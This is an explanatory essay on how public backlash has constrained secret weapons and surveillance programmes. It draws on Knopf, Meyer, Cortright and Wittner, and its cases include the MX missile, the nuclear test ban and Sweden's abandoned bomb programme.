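# Public backlash as a restraint on state weapons, surveillance and AI programmes

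## How public anger can reach a weapons or surveillance programme

Governments develop many of their most dangerous technologies inside military, intelligence and weapons agencies, which often work under secrecy rules. Since the 1950s some of their programmes have met a public backlash, meaning organised or widespread opposition that threatens officials with a loss of votes, money, allies or legal authority. Crowds marched against nuclear tests and later against missiles. Legislators and civil-liberties groups fought the bulk collection of phone records, and by 2026 the disputes had spread to military uses of AI. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much this opposition changed what governments did.

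Public anger can reach a secret weapons or surveillance programme through the politicians it depends on, even though the people who run it do not stand for election and voters cannot object to something they have never heard of. A security agency does not set its own budget or legal powers. It belongs to the executive, which is the president or prime minister and the departments and agencies under them, and the head of the executive has to win elections and hold a party together. Legislators supply the money, and allied governments may supply bases or territory. Officials therefore have to consider what they expect to lose politically if the programme becomes known and unpopular. That expectation can restrain them before anyone has protested. This kind of restraint is hard to observe because officials can quietly drop a project for fear of a scandal, without any march or vote.

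### Four routes from protest to policy

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined how protest influences policy in his 1991 Stanford dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*. He compared the protests against nuclear testing under Eisenhower and Kennedy with two campaigns of the Reagan years, one for a "freeze" on both superpowers' nuclear arsenals and one for a complete test ban. Citizens' movements affected policy in every case he studied, though the size of the effect and how it came about varied. He found four mechanisms, each of which he describes as an interaction between protest and a factor outside the protesters' control. Whether protest can work through a given mechanism depends largely on whether that factor is present.

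Electoral pressure depends on opinion beyond the protesters themselves. A march by people who would never have voted for the president does little political damage, but the president's party can lose seats if a majority backs the same demand. This pressure worked in the case of the Iraq war, but slowly. Cortright (2024), a scholar who was also an organiser of the antiwar movement, recounts in *Peace Movements and Policy* that more than 10 million people demonstrated on 15 February 2003 and that George W. Bush invaded anyway. The war then helped the Democrats win Congress in 2006 and helped Barack Obama win his party's nomination in 2008. The last troops left in December 2011, nearly nine years after the march.

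Public anger can also work through a split among elites. Activism can break the consensus behind a president's policy, or change which side has the winning coalition in Congress. In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer argues that the split comes before the protest. On his account, nuclear policy is usually left to experts who disagree with one another but trust that they will get a hearing. When one faction starts to lose badly, its members take their case to the public. Meyer draws on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that the losers in any political fight gain by bringing in new participants. If this is right, a security agency whose experts all agree has rather little to fear from the public, because the people best placed to raise the alarm have no reason to.

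In the bureaucratic route, activists produce ideas that some officials find useful against their rivals inside the executive. This requires a divided executive, but officials need not fear public protest. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, describes such a division in early 1981, when Reagan's advisers split sharply over whether to reopen missile talks that West European leaders wanted. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, gives the example of the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies, run by the freeze campaigner Randall Forsberg, which supplied officials with analysis while drafting proposals that could also mobilise the public. Sometimes the pressure helps create a lasting institution inside government. Meyer counts the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which became a freestanding body in 1961,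 as partly a response to political pressure, and its staff kept arms control on the government's internal agenda for decades.

The remaining route is the public diplomacy of foreign governments, especially the Soviet Union in Knopf's cases. A rival power makes a public offer, and activists at home ask why their own government will not accept it. The risk is that opponents can accuse the activists of helping the enemy. Cortright argues that the freeze campaigners weakened that charge by addressing their demand to Moscow as well as Washington.

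The effect of any of these routes depends on the stage a policy has reached. In a 2018 paper summing up his research, Knopf writes that protest can matter a good deal in setting the agenda. For instance, it moved a halt to nuclear testing up the agenda, ahead of the arms-control ideas that Eisenhower preferred. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the details. They could matter again at ratification, if they supported the treaty and had a like-minded president to work with.

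Meyer observes that public mobilisation falls once institutions appear able to handle the problem, and that political leaders have used arms talks to manage domestic opposition as well as the arms race. A government under pressure may therefore find it easier to make a visible concession than a substantive one.

### When an agency would go ahead

Some simple arithmetic helps to show how secrecy, anger and fear of a rival combine. The rule that follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how any real agency behaves. Suppose that officials go ahead with a programme if

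B > C + p × L

where B is the benefit they expect, C is the direct cost in money and staff, p is the chance of exposure, and L is the political loss they would suffer if exposure came. Set B at 100, C at 40 and L at 200, all in the same arbitrary units.

With p at 0.2, the expected political loss is 40 and the total cost is 80. That is 20 less than the benefit, so the officials go ahead with the programme. With p at 0.5, the expected loss is 100 and the total cost is 140, so they drop it. The tipping point is p = 0.3, where the total cost equals the benefit.

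The public is equally hostile in both cases, and only the secrecy differs. Classification, short briefing lists and vague budget lines all keep p low. Protesters' anger alone therefore has little effect on a well-hidden programme. At p = 0.2, the loss L would have to rise from 200 to more than 300 before the officials changed their minds. A leak or an inspector's report that raised p above 0.3 would also change their minds, even if the public grew no angrier.

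A programme is also more likely to be exposed the longer it runs. If the chance of exposure is one in ten each year, it is about 27 per cent over three years and 34 per cent over four. With the numbers above, officials would approve a three-year project but refuse a four-year one with the same benefit and direct cost.

B rises when officials believe that an enemy is building the same weapon, because going without it then looks much worse. If B rises to 150, they proceed even when p is 0.5. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), in a paper critical of the disarmament movement, argues that civil-society activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Officials who accept this will expect the enemy not to match their restraint, which raises B further. This argument is strong against a movement that presses only its own government, but weaker against a demand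 that both sides halt, provided that each can check the other.

Danger can also lower L. Substantial American peace movements largely collapsed when the country entered the Civil War and the two world wars, according to a talk published by History News Network. Polls recorded a sharp but temporary drop in peace sentiment after the country entered the Vietnam, Gulf and Iraq wars. A government that can point to an enemy therefore has a larger benefit to gain and faces a more forgiving public.

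Officials who lose the argument can still relocate a cancelled programme, which means continuing it in another agency, place or technical form, or under another name. If the move adds 10 to the direct cost and brings p back down to 0.2, the total is 90 and the programme is worth running again.

| Situation | B | C | p | L | C + p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-kept secret | 100 | 40 | 0.2 | 200 | 80 | Goes ahead |
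| Exposure likely | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 200 | 140 | Stops |
| Exposure likely, feared rival | 150 | 40 | 0.5 | 200 | 140 | Goes ahead |
| Relocated after cancellation | 100 | 50 | 0.2 | 200 | 90 | Goes ahead |

Relocation has happened in practice. Meyer notes that after the 1963 test ban, nuclear tests moved out of the atmosphere but increased in number.

The rule leaves out at least two important factors. The first is who bears the loss. The agency enjoys most of the benefit B, while much of the loss L may fall on a president or prime minister who knows few of the details, so a programme's managers may run a risk that their political superiors would refuse. The second is that L changes over time, and officials who expect it to grow may hurry. American support for invading Iraq fell from 74 per cent in November 2001 to 53 per cent in August 2002, in the Gallup polls that Cortright cites. On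 the eve of the invasion, Bush told the prime ministers of Spain and Portugal that public opinion would not improve. Cortright argues that the opposition helped to rush the administration into war without proper planning or enough troops, since sending the force that commanders wanted would have meant admitting that a major war was coming. If so, the backlash changed the policy for the worse.

### What a legislature can do

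Protesters cannot cancel a contract themselves, so they usually need legislators. The most direct legislative tool is the appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend money for a stated purpose. Legislators can refuse an appropriation, shrink it or attach conditions. They can also write a sunset clause into a statute, which ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Hearings let them question officials and make facts public, which raises p in the rule above. Legislators can also hold up a nominee until they get an answer or a promise, where senior appointments need the legislature's consent, as they do in the US Senate.

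How much these tools can achieve against an unwilling president depends on which side needs the votes. If the US Congress passes a bill to stop a programme that the president wants, the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote of both houses, which is 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators when all members vote. The president needs only 146 representatives or 34 senators to sustain the veto, and the president's own party can nearly always supply them.

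This is why opponents of a programme seek a cross-party coalition, an alliance of legislators or groups who disagree on most matters but oppose the same programme. Even a large majority may not be enough. In May 1983 the House passed a non-binding resolution for a nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149, a margin that Cortright calls lopsided. That was seven votes short of two-thirds of those voting, and the Senate rejected the measure. In 2007 opponents of the Iraq war won major votes in Congress to withdraw the troops, but none of those measures became law.

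When a legal power is due to expire, the president needs a new law to keep it, and opponents only have to block that law. A majority in either chamber can do so, as can 41 senators, because ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes. Opponents don't need enough votes to override a veto. In 2026 a US surveillance power lapsed because Congress had not renewed it. Annual appropriations give opponents some of the same advantage, since the money runs out if Congress does nothing. This leverage is weaker in practice because defence money usually comes in very large bills, and few members will vote down a whole bill to stop a single item, so they fight over amendments instead.

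The campaign against the MX missile shows how public opposition can limit a weapons programme. The original plan called for 200 missiles with ten warheads each, moving around 25,000 square miles of desert in Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, environmentalists, Native American communities, taxpayer groups and the Mormon Church together defeated the basing scheme. The missile programme continued, and the argument moved to Congress, which in December 1982 turned down Reagan's request to begin production at once. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had ever before lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation, though they added that the votes only delayed the funding. The missile's opponents lost many of the dozens of votes that followed, but they won often enough that a compromise in 1985 limited the force to 50 missiles, a quarter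 of the original number.

Al Gore, a Democrat, and William Cohen, a Republican, were among a small group of members of Congress who made their support for the missile conditional on a more serious effort at arms negotiations. By late 1983 the administration had accepted congressional proposals for a more flexible position in the talks. Disarmament groups reasonably rejected the trade because it kept the missile programme going. But Congress probably could not have mustered two-thirds of both houses to dictate a negotiating position to Reagan, whereas a handful of members from both parties could shift him because he needed their votes for the missile.

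Lobbyists influenced these votes largely because they had voters behind them. Cortright describes a network that could get hundreds or even thousands of registered voters in a legislator's home district to act at short notice. He develops the argument in *Protest and Policy in the Iraq, Nuclear Freeze and Vietnam Peace Movements* (2025), which compares the three movements and treats pressure from outside institutions and work inside them as reinforcing each other.

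Meyer is more sceptical about Congress, writing that its members can generally exert only indirect influence on nuclear weapons policy. That description doesn't fit the MX missile well, perhaps because of the missile's physical character. It needed an enormous area of land and a large, visible line in the budget, and its opponents could attack both. A surveillance programme that runs on existing equipment under a secret legal opinion offers neither target, so what worked against the missile may not work there.

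### How to tell whether a backlash caused a change

A government may change course after a protest for unrelated reasons. A convincing case that the protest caused the change needs internal records of officials weighing the public reaction, timing that fits, and good reasons to reject other explanations.

The most useful records are papers that officials wrote before they decided, and what they say afterwards is much less useful. Meyer points out that political leaders are reluctant to credit protesters, particularly on national security, and he concludes that memoirs and interviews provide little evidence of influence. A minister's silence about protests therefore proves almost nothing, and nor does a minister's praise. In December 2011 the director of the White House Office of Public Engagement telephoned Cortright to say that the withdrawal from Iraq would not have been possible without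 the antiwar movement, but that office's job was to maintain good relations with groups like his. Cortright himself acknowledges that Obama was following a timeline that the Bush administration had set, a simpler explanation that the director's praise does not rule out.

A policy change credited to a backlash should come after the backlash and before any other event that could explain the change. Cortright relies on this test when he credits the freeze movement with Reagan's softer nuclear policy, which began before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow and so cannot have been caused by him. Even when the timing fits, the backlash may not be the cause. Meyer warns that protest and policy influence each other, and his own theory points to a further difficulty. If a dispute among experts sets off the protests, that dispute might have changed the policy without them.

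The hardest part of showing that protest changed a policy is usually ruling out other causes. Many people credited the American arms buildup with producing the nuclear treaties of the Reagan era. The first President Bush claimed in 1992 that the government had not listened to the freeze movement and that "peace through strength" had worked. Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. Their testimony weakens the buildup theory, although defeated rivals have their own reasons to deny being intimidated. Even if true, it would not show that protest caused the treaties.

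Statistical analysis partly avoids the problem of self-interested witnesses. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) used statistics and case studies to examine American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, weighing several possible causes at once. Protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. This is better evidence than anyone's recollections, but it concerns the opening of negotiations, the stage where Knopf finds protest has the most influence, and a government can open talks without giving up any weapons.

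What counts as a change also matters. Meyer proposes looking for policy shifts that are hard to explain without the movement, and tracking them in military doctrine, new technology, spending, arms control and official rhetoric. These deserve very different weights, because a president can soften a speech in an afternoon, whereas cutting 150 missiles from a programme takes money from people who will fight to keep it. When a government says it has cancelled a programme outright, researchers need to follow the programme's staff, budget and technical work for some years, because a programme that has moved elsewhere can look just like one that has ended.

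## Nuclear testing and Sweden's bomb programme, 1945 to 1968

### Decisions behind closed doors

The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs during the Second World War, never met a public backlash, because hardly anyone outside it knew what it was for. Patterson (1945), then Under Secretary of War, explained in a memo that its money came from appropriations for the Army's Corps of Engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production". When the War Department wanted more, its officials met a House subcommittee in secret, mentioned the project "in a general way" and said it was the reason for the large sums. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million, roughly $12 billion today, in a clause that looked innocuous. Only eight legislators knew what they were funding, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

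The Manhattan Project was too big to hide completely. The site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, housed about 75,000 workers, and Patterson wrote that members of Congress had heard a good deal about the project from their constituents. Aftergood (2014), drawing on a declassified official history, reports more than 1,500 leak investigations. This exposure did not stop the work. Congressional leaders told their colleagues that the spending was part of the war effort and should not be questioned. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that when Senator Harry Truman began asking about the costs, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. In wartime, even a partly exposed programme caused little political trouble. Aftergood regards the project as the template for the secret programmes of the Cold War, with their hidden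 budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a crash effort to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The commission ran the American weapons programme, and its scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the idea in late October on technical, policy and moral grounds. The advisers were unanimous, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*.

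According to Meyer, this kind of split among experts usually leads the losing side to appeal to the public. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) describes how a leak made the secret argument public. Papers in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* show that the commissioners had already thought public discussion unavoidable, because a congressional committee with several enthusiasts for the bomb was about to take up the question.

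The discussion did not change Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. He made it on 31 January 1950, only four months after announcing the Soviet explosion, on the advice of a special committee of the National Security Council. His letter to the commission's chairman ordered a study of whether the weapon was feasible and restricted further official information about it (NonPro Archive, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023). In public, he said only that he had told the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one (Truman, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). According to an article in The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March.

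The hydrogen bomb programme might have survived even without secrecy, though. According to Wittner's encyclopedia article *Nuclear Protest Movements*, the public grew more hawkish in the late 1940s and disarmament groups lost members fast, partly because people confused them with Communist-led rivals. A longer and more open debate would probably have taken place in the same public mood.

### Fallout reaches the public

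The hydrogen bomb became a public issue when the United States tested it. On 1 March 1954, the 15-megaton Castle Bravo test destroyed an island in Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and drew its remains into a radioactive plume that drifted around the world. Paradowski (2023), in *Scientists Campaign Against Nuclear Testing*, reports that every crew member of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese trawler downwind, developed radiation poisoning, and one died. Radioactive material also entered the food chain and built up in fish, creating dangers hundreds of miles from the test site.

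In Japan a group of women started a petition against nuclear weapons that 32 million people eventually signed, according to the editor's introduction to Wittner's *The Power of Protest* (2004). Officials could not keep fallout secret as they could a bomb's design. Fallout also reached people's food, which gave those with no interest in strategy a reason to care.

Strontium-90 was the isotope that caused most alarm. It behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from contaminated pasture into cows' milk, and a growing child's body builds it into bones and teeth. In about 1958 the biologist Barry Commoner and others founded the St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, and one of its first projects was a survey of baby teeth. The method suited a citizens' group because children shed these teeth anyway. Each tooth holds strontium from the period when it formed, so a laboratory can measure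 past exposure without taking a sample from a living child. The survey found high levels of strontium-90 in the teeth of St. Louis children. This was evidence that fallout had entered their bodies, though it could not show how many of them would become ill.

Scientists disagreed about how dangerous fallout was. The chemist Linus Pauling debated the physicist Edward Teller on a San Francisco television station in February 1958. Pauling argued that fallout was causing leukaemia and bone cancer, and that thousands of children were being born disabled because of it. Teller replied that fallout added only a small fraction to natural radiation and was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight.

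Teller could be right about the small risk to each person and Pauling about the deaths worldwide, if even very small doses of radiation do harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that fallout gave each person one extra chance in a million of a fatal cancer. Nobody would notice that risk in their own life, but among the roughly 3 billion people then alive it would mean about 3,000 deaths. The main scientific question was whether such small doses do any harm at all. Hermann Muller, the leading expert on genetic damage from radiation, believed that harm rose in direct proportion to total exposure and that no dose was safe.

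Pauling had already shown that many scientists shared his worry. After a speech at Washington University in St. Louis on 15 May 1957, he, Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon drafted a short appeal for an international agreement to stop testing. More than 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen, took the appeal to the United Nations with more than 9,000 signatures, by Paradowski's count. Wittner's count is higher, at 11,000 signers from 49 countries, including 2,875 Americans, perhaps because signatures kept arriving.

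The government put pressure on Pauling over this work. The secretary of health, education and welfare ended funding for one of his research projects, and in 1960 a congressional subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures. He refused, partly to protect early-career scientists, and the subcommittee backed down.

Organisations turned public alarm into political pressure. Norman Cousins and other critics of testing founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and its startling newspaper advertisements helped it attract about 25,000 members. The Student Peace Union, founded in 1959, held the largest disarmament vigil at the White House up to that time in early 1962. Women Strike for Peace, which began in 1961, picketed, lobbied and rallied for a test ban treaty.

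American opinion seems to have shifted quickly towards a test ban. Paradowski cites Gallup polls in which support rose from 20 per cent in 1957 to more than 60 per cent in 1960. He does not give the wording of the questions, which matters because a person might reject a halt by the United States alone but welcome one that also bound the Soviet Union. The United States had also stopped testing by 1960, so supporting a ban no longer meant asking the president to end tests that were under way. In 1956, when the country was still testing, the Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson had campaigned for a ban and lost to Dwight Eisenhower, who argued that ending the tests would put the country at a military disadvantage.

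### From the moratorium to the treaty

Eisenhower came to office willing to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. He said they should "be used exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, came to see "a popular and diplomatic pressure for limitation of armament" that he thought the United States could not resist without losing the good will of its allies and the support of many of its own people. In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own. Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is". The United States and Harold Macmillan's government in Britain then joined the halt.

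These quotations, which Wittner assembled, are good evidence of their kind. Eisenhower clearly thought the protesters were wrong and gave way anyway, so he had no reason to exaggerate their influence. But the quotations do not show how much the American public influenced the decision compared with the Soviet offer and the allies. Dulles named the allies first, and Eisenhower yielded only after the Soviet Union had stopped testing. Protest here worked together with a rival's public diplomacy, which is one of the routes Knopf identified.

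The halt had ended by the autumn of 1961, when the Soviet Union was again testing in the atmosphere. At a National Security Council meeting that November, according to the minutes, John F. Kennedy "voiced doubts that we could ever test in Nevada again", and gave domestic politics as the reason. Stevenson, by then his ambassador to the United Nations, pointed out that it would be difficult to test at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll.

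Those minutes are probably the best piece of evidence that protest worried Kennedy, since the officials were talking privately before they had decided what to do. But the worry had limited effects. The United States held one more series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific before the treaty, and it was still testing underground in Nevada in the 1980s.

Kennedy also used a leader of the protest movement as a go-between. He urged Cousins, who was due to meet the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to use the meeting to help bring about a treaty. American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in the summer of 1963. It ended above-ground testing by the three countries, but it allowed underground tests and did not provide for on-site inspections.

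Kennedy then needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which the US Constitution requires for any treaty, so just over a third of senators could block it. To win ratification, he made important concessions to the military, including a promise to carry out an aggressive programme of underground tests. The treaty took effect on 10 October 1963.

American and Soviet nuclear testing sped up after 1963. Paradowski counts nearly 500 tests from 1945 to 1963, most of them above ground, and more than 700 from 1963 to 1981, all underground. The average rose from about 27 tests a year to about 39. Meanwhile, strontium-90 in milk and in children's bones fell dramatically. The campaign had succeeded for a parent in St. Louis, but for anyone who wanted to slow the arms race, it had mostly relocated the explosions.

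Few people objected to the underground tests because, according to Paradowski, fallout had angered the public more than testing itself. The movement faded after 1963. *Nuclear Protest Movements* attributes this largely to the movement's success, which led many activists to think they could return to private life, and adds that others turned to opposing the Vietnam War from 1965.

### How much of this was the protesters' doing

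Wittner argues that governments naturally drift towards nuclear weapons and nuclear war, and that mass protest is the reason they have held back. He compares writing a history of nuclear restraint without the disarmament movement to writing a history of civil rights laws without the civil rights movement. He counts the test ban and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 among the movement's results.

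Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave the major credit for the test ban treaty to SANE and Women Strike for Peace. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that the treaty "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Their accounts carry weight because both men knew the negotiations from inside. But they were looking back on a popular treaty and had nothing to lose by crediting the public, so their testimony deserves less weight than the minutes of 1961.

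Paradowski credits the scientists with rousing the public but thinks the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did more than any other event to make the negotiations succeed. Coming so close to nuclear war sobered Kennedy and Khrushchev and made both willing to compromise. This explanation is persuasive about the date of the treaty, but it doesn't account for the moratorium, which began four years before the crisis, or for why the two leaders settled on a test ban rather than some other agreement. Years of argument over fallout had made a ban the obvious candidate, which fits Knopf's finding that protest influences the agenda more than the final terms.

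The American government had a reason to limit nuclear testing that did not depend on public protest. It feared proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and a country that promises not to test in the air has a harder time developing a bomb. By 1960 it firmly opposed a bomb even for Sweden, a friendly democracy. Still, anyone concerned mainly with proliferation should have preferred a ban on all tests, and the negotiators did not produce one.

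Verification helps to explain why the treaty banned atmospheric tests but not underground ones. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test from a distance by its radioactive debris, but seismologists at the time could mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake. A government that distrusted its rival and could not send inspectors might therefore accept a ban above ground and refuse one below. A government that wanted only to calm the public about fallout would have accepted the same treaty, so the terms alone cannot show whether verification or public concern mattered more.

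The most defensible reading is that protest made governments want some kind of ban, while the missile crisis and the problem of verification largely determined its timing and scope. Wittner makes a more restrained claim in the encyclopedia article, that public clamour "contributed substantially" to the moratorium and the first arms control treaties. The records of Eisenhower and Kennedy support this claim much better than they support the comparison with civil rights.

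His claim about nuclear war is harder to assess. When some of Eisenhower's officials wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons, the president answered that this "would raise serious political problems" given the state of world opinion. Bundy later said that no president could have expected Americans' support after using the bomb in Vietnam, and Richard Nixon recalled that using it would have caused an uproar at home and abroad that damaged his whole foreign policy. These statements show that presidents expected a backlash but not that the expectation was decisive, because they also had to consider how the Soviet Union might respond, and military commanders may have seen few useful targets.

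### The Swedish bomb

Sweden offers a clearer test of whether opponents can stop a weapon, because it had much of what it needed to build one and never did. It was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union and had large deposits of low-grade uranium. Weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, its military leaders asked the new National Defence Research Agency (FOA) for a study. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how FOA then worked with a government-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, on a civilian nuclear power programme that could also supply plutonium for weapons. By 1955 FOA had concluded that it could make a bomb if it had the plutonium. Its goal was 100 tactical weapons, small enough to use against an invading army.

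Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the plans. That year the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, made the question public himself by publishing a report that called for Swedish nuclear weapons, presumably because he hoped to win the debate.

The political parties now had to take sides. The Conservatives wanted the bomb, the Liberals leaned towards it without committing themselves, and the Centre Party had no position. The governing Social Democrats were split. Tage Erlander, their prime minister from 1946 to 1969, initially favoured the bomb. He had studied physics at university and took advice from an old friend, a physics professor.

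The strongest resistance came from the Federation of Social Democratic Women, under Inga Thorsson. When the party board met in February 1956, Erlander proposed postponing the decision, arguing that the technical facts were not yet clear and that a Swedish bomb might disturb disarmament talks between the superpowers. Thorsson announced that her federation would oppose the bomb publicly, and she and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, walked out of the meeting in protest. Erlander won a postponement until 1958, which each faction could accept because it gave opponents time to campaign and supporters time to prepare.

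Twenty-one well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition in 1958 that led to the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons (AMSA). AMSA recruited from a fairly broad political spectrum and sent respected figures to speak and debate around the country. It barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that nobody could dismiss it as a Soviet front. Labour unions, churches and temperance societies joined the opposition. Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the question of a Swedish bomb between 1954 and 1959.

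*The Swedish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament* describes how a younger campaign, KMA, later adopted the Easter marches and sit-downs of the British disarmament movement. In the autumn of 1961, KMA members staged illegal sit-downs outside the Soviet embassy in Stockholm against atmospheric tests. These protests made it harder to accuse them of siding with Moscow.

Public opinion turned decisively over these years. The 1957 and 1965 polls below come from Jonter. For the 2025 figures, Cassel, Rönnerstrand and colleagues asked 1,776 people whether acquiring nuclear weapons was a good or bad proposal for Sweden (*Har svenskarna slutat ängslas och lärt sig älska bomben?*, 2026).

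| Year | For a Swedish bomb | Against | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1965 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| 2025 | 13% | 67% | 20% |

### "Protection research"

By 1958 the postponed decision was due, and FOA gave the government two plans: a device programme to design a bomb, and a protection programme to study how to defend Sweden against other countries' bombs. In July the Swedish parliament approved the protection programme and left open the question of acquiring nuclear weapons, a policy the government called "freedom of action".

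The two plans were fairly similar. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001), a study of FOA's declassified files, gives estimates of 395 people and about 120 million kronor for the device programme, and 283 people and about 100 million kronor for the protection programme. Even the protection programme included making plutonium, though not necessarily of weapons grade. Some of the overlap was justified, because a country can hardly plan its defences against a weapon without knowing how the weapon works.

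In 1960 the government forbade FOA to do research aimed at producing basic technical and economic information for making nuclear weapons. That same year AB Atomenergi completed studies for FOA on how to produce weapons-grade plutonium, with detailed costs and staffing for a factory. Swedish investigators have since disagreed about whether this broke the rules. Christer Larsson, writing in the magazine *Ny Teknik*, accused a small group of ministers, officers and scientists of deceiving parliament and the public. A 1987 government inquiry led by Olof Forssberg found that FOA had always stayed within its limits.

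Jonter takes a position between them. He thinks Larsson exaggerates, because parliament never banned every preparation for a bomb and its defence committee had the right to see the secret papers. But he concludes that FOA went beyond its instructions a few times between 1958 and 1962, and that the government must have known. He sees the term "protection research" as a political device that let ministers escape criticism while work useful for a bomb continued. From the 1962–63 budget year the government stopped issuing the restriction.

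For several years the backlash changed the programme's name more than its content, but it did limit how far the work could go. In 1960 the government refused FOA 5.6 million kronor for weapon design work because the request went against the 1958 decision. Jonter believes that ministers later avoided asking parliament for wider powers because resistance had grown and parliament would very likely have refused. FOA could continue studies and laboratory work under the old permission, but building a plant to extract plutonium from reactor fuel, or starting production, required a vote that the government did not want to risk.

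### Why Sweden gave up the bomb

Cost was the most obvious of several other pressures working against the bomb at the same time, but the estimates do not make it look decisive. A military study group reported in 1962 that 100 weapons, with the means to deliver them, would cost between 1,115 and 1,988 million kronor. That was about 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden built them between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7 per cent if the work was spread over some 15 years. The group wanted the bomb and may have been optimistic, but Sweden could have afforded well above its estimates.

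How the bomb's cost would be divided among the services mattered more than the total. The army and navy feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear money, and the air force had begun to worry that bombs would reduce the budget for its new fighter aircraft. American strategists were also moving away from plans for massive nuclear retaliation, which led Swedish officers to reconsider how useful the weapons would be. The commander-in-chief had campaigned publicly for the bomb in 1954, but by 1965 his successor was calling it a political matter and asking only for research money.

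The United States made a Swedish bomb harder to build by cutting the price of enriched uranium for civilian reactors and requiring buyers to promise not to use it for weapons. Sweden had planned to run its reactors on its own natural uranium, which would have let it make plutonium without foreign inspectors, but the American fuel was so much cheaper that the civilian industry wanted to switch.

In January 1963 the Swedish chemist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the low price was a political tactic. Seaborg denied it and asked whether Sweden was planning nuclear weapons. Rydberg said there was no such programme, although the protection research would be of practical value if Sweden decided to start one. Jonter left American motives open in 2001, but in 2019 he wrote that Washington had lowered the price to limit proliferation.

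Many officers also came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden anyway. A 1960 National Security Council document stated that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter has found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but the military command sensed a change in American attitudes and concluded that Sweden was under the American nuclear umbrella. This lowered the benefit of having a bomb, B in the previous section's rule, and made it easier for the Conservatives to drop their support.

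The order of events helps to separate these causes. The party board postponed the decision in 1956, and a year later supporters of the bomb still slightly outnumbered its opponents in the polls, so a hostile majority cannot have forced the first delay. Erlander feared that his own party would break up, and a fairly small group of organised women had made that fear credible. Most of the other obstacles grew after the delay had begun. American policy had hardened by 1960, the armed services quarrelled in the early 1960s, and the date for a first bomb slipped from 1966 to 1972 because the civilian reactors were late. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, a long-standing opponent of the bomb, that it would make Sweden more vulnerable.

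On this reading, the protesters mainly delayed the decision, and during the delay the case for the bomb collapsed for other reasons as well. Even an approved programme might not have survived. It would still have needed heavy water for its reactors, which Norway might not have supplied in sufficient quantity, and Washington could have threatened to withhold the missile technology that Sweden was buying. But a programme approved by a vote would have had staff, contracts and factories to defend by the time those problems arose. Jonter himself credits a combination of public opposition, the needs of civilian nuclear power and American policy, and he doubts that Sweden would have changed course without Erlander's skilful handling.

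In 1966 the government rejected FOA's plan for further preparations and parliament backed the decision, which in practice ended the bomb programme. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and ratified it in January 1970.

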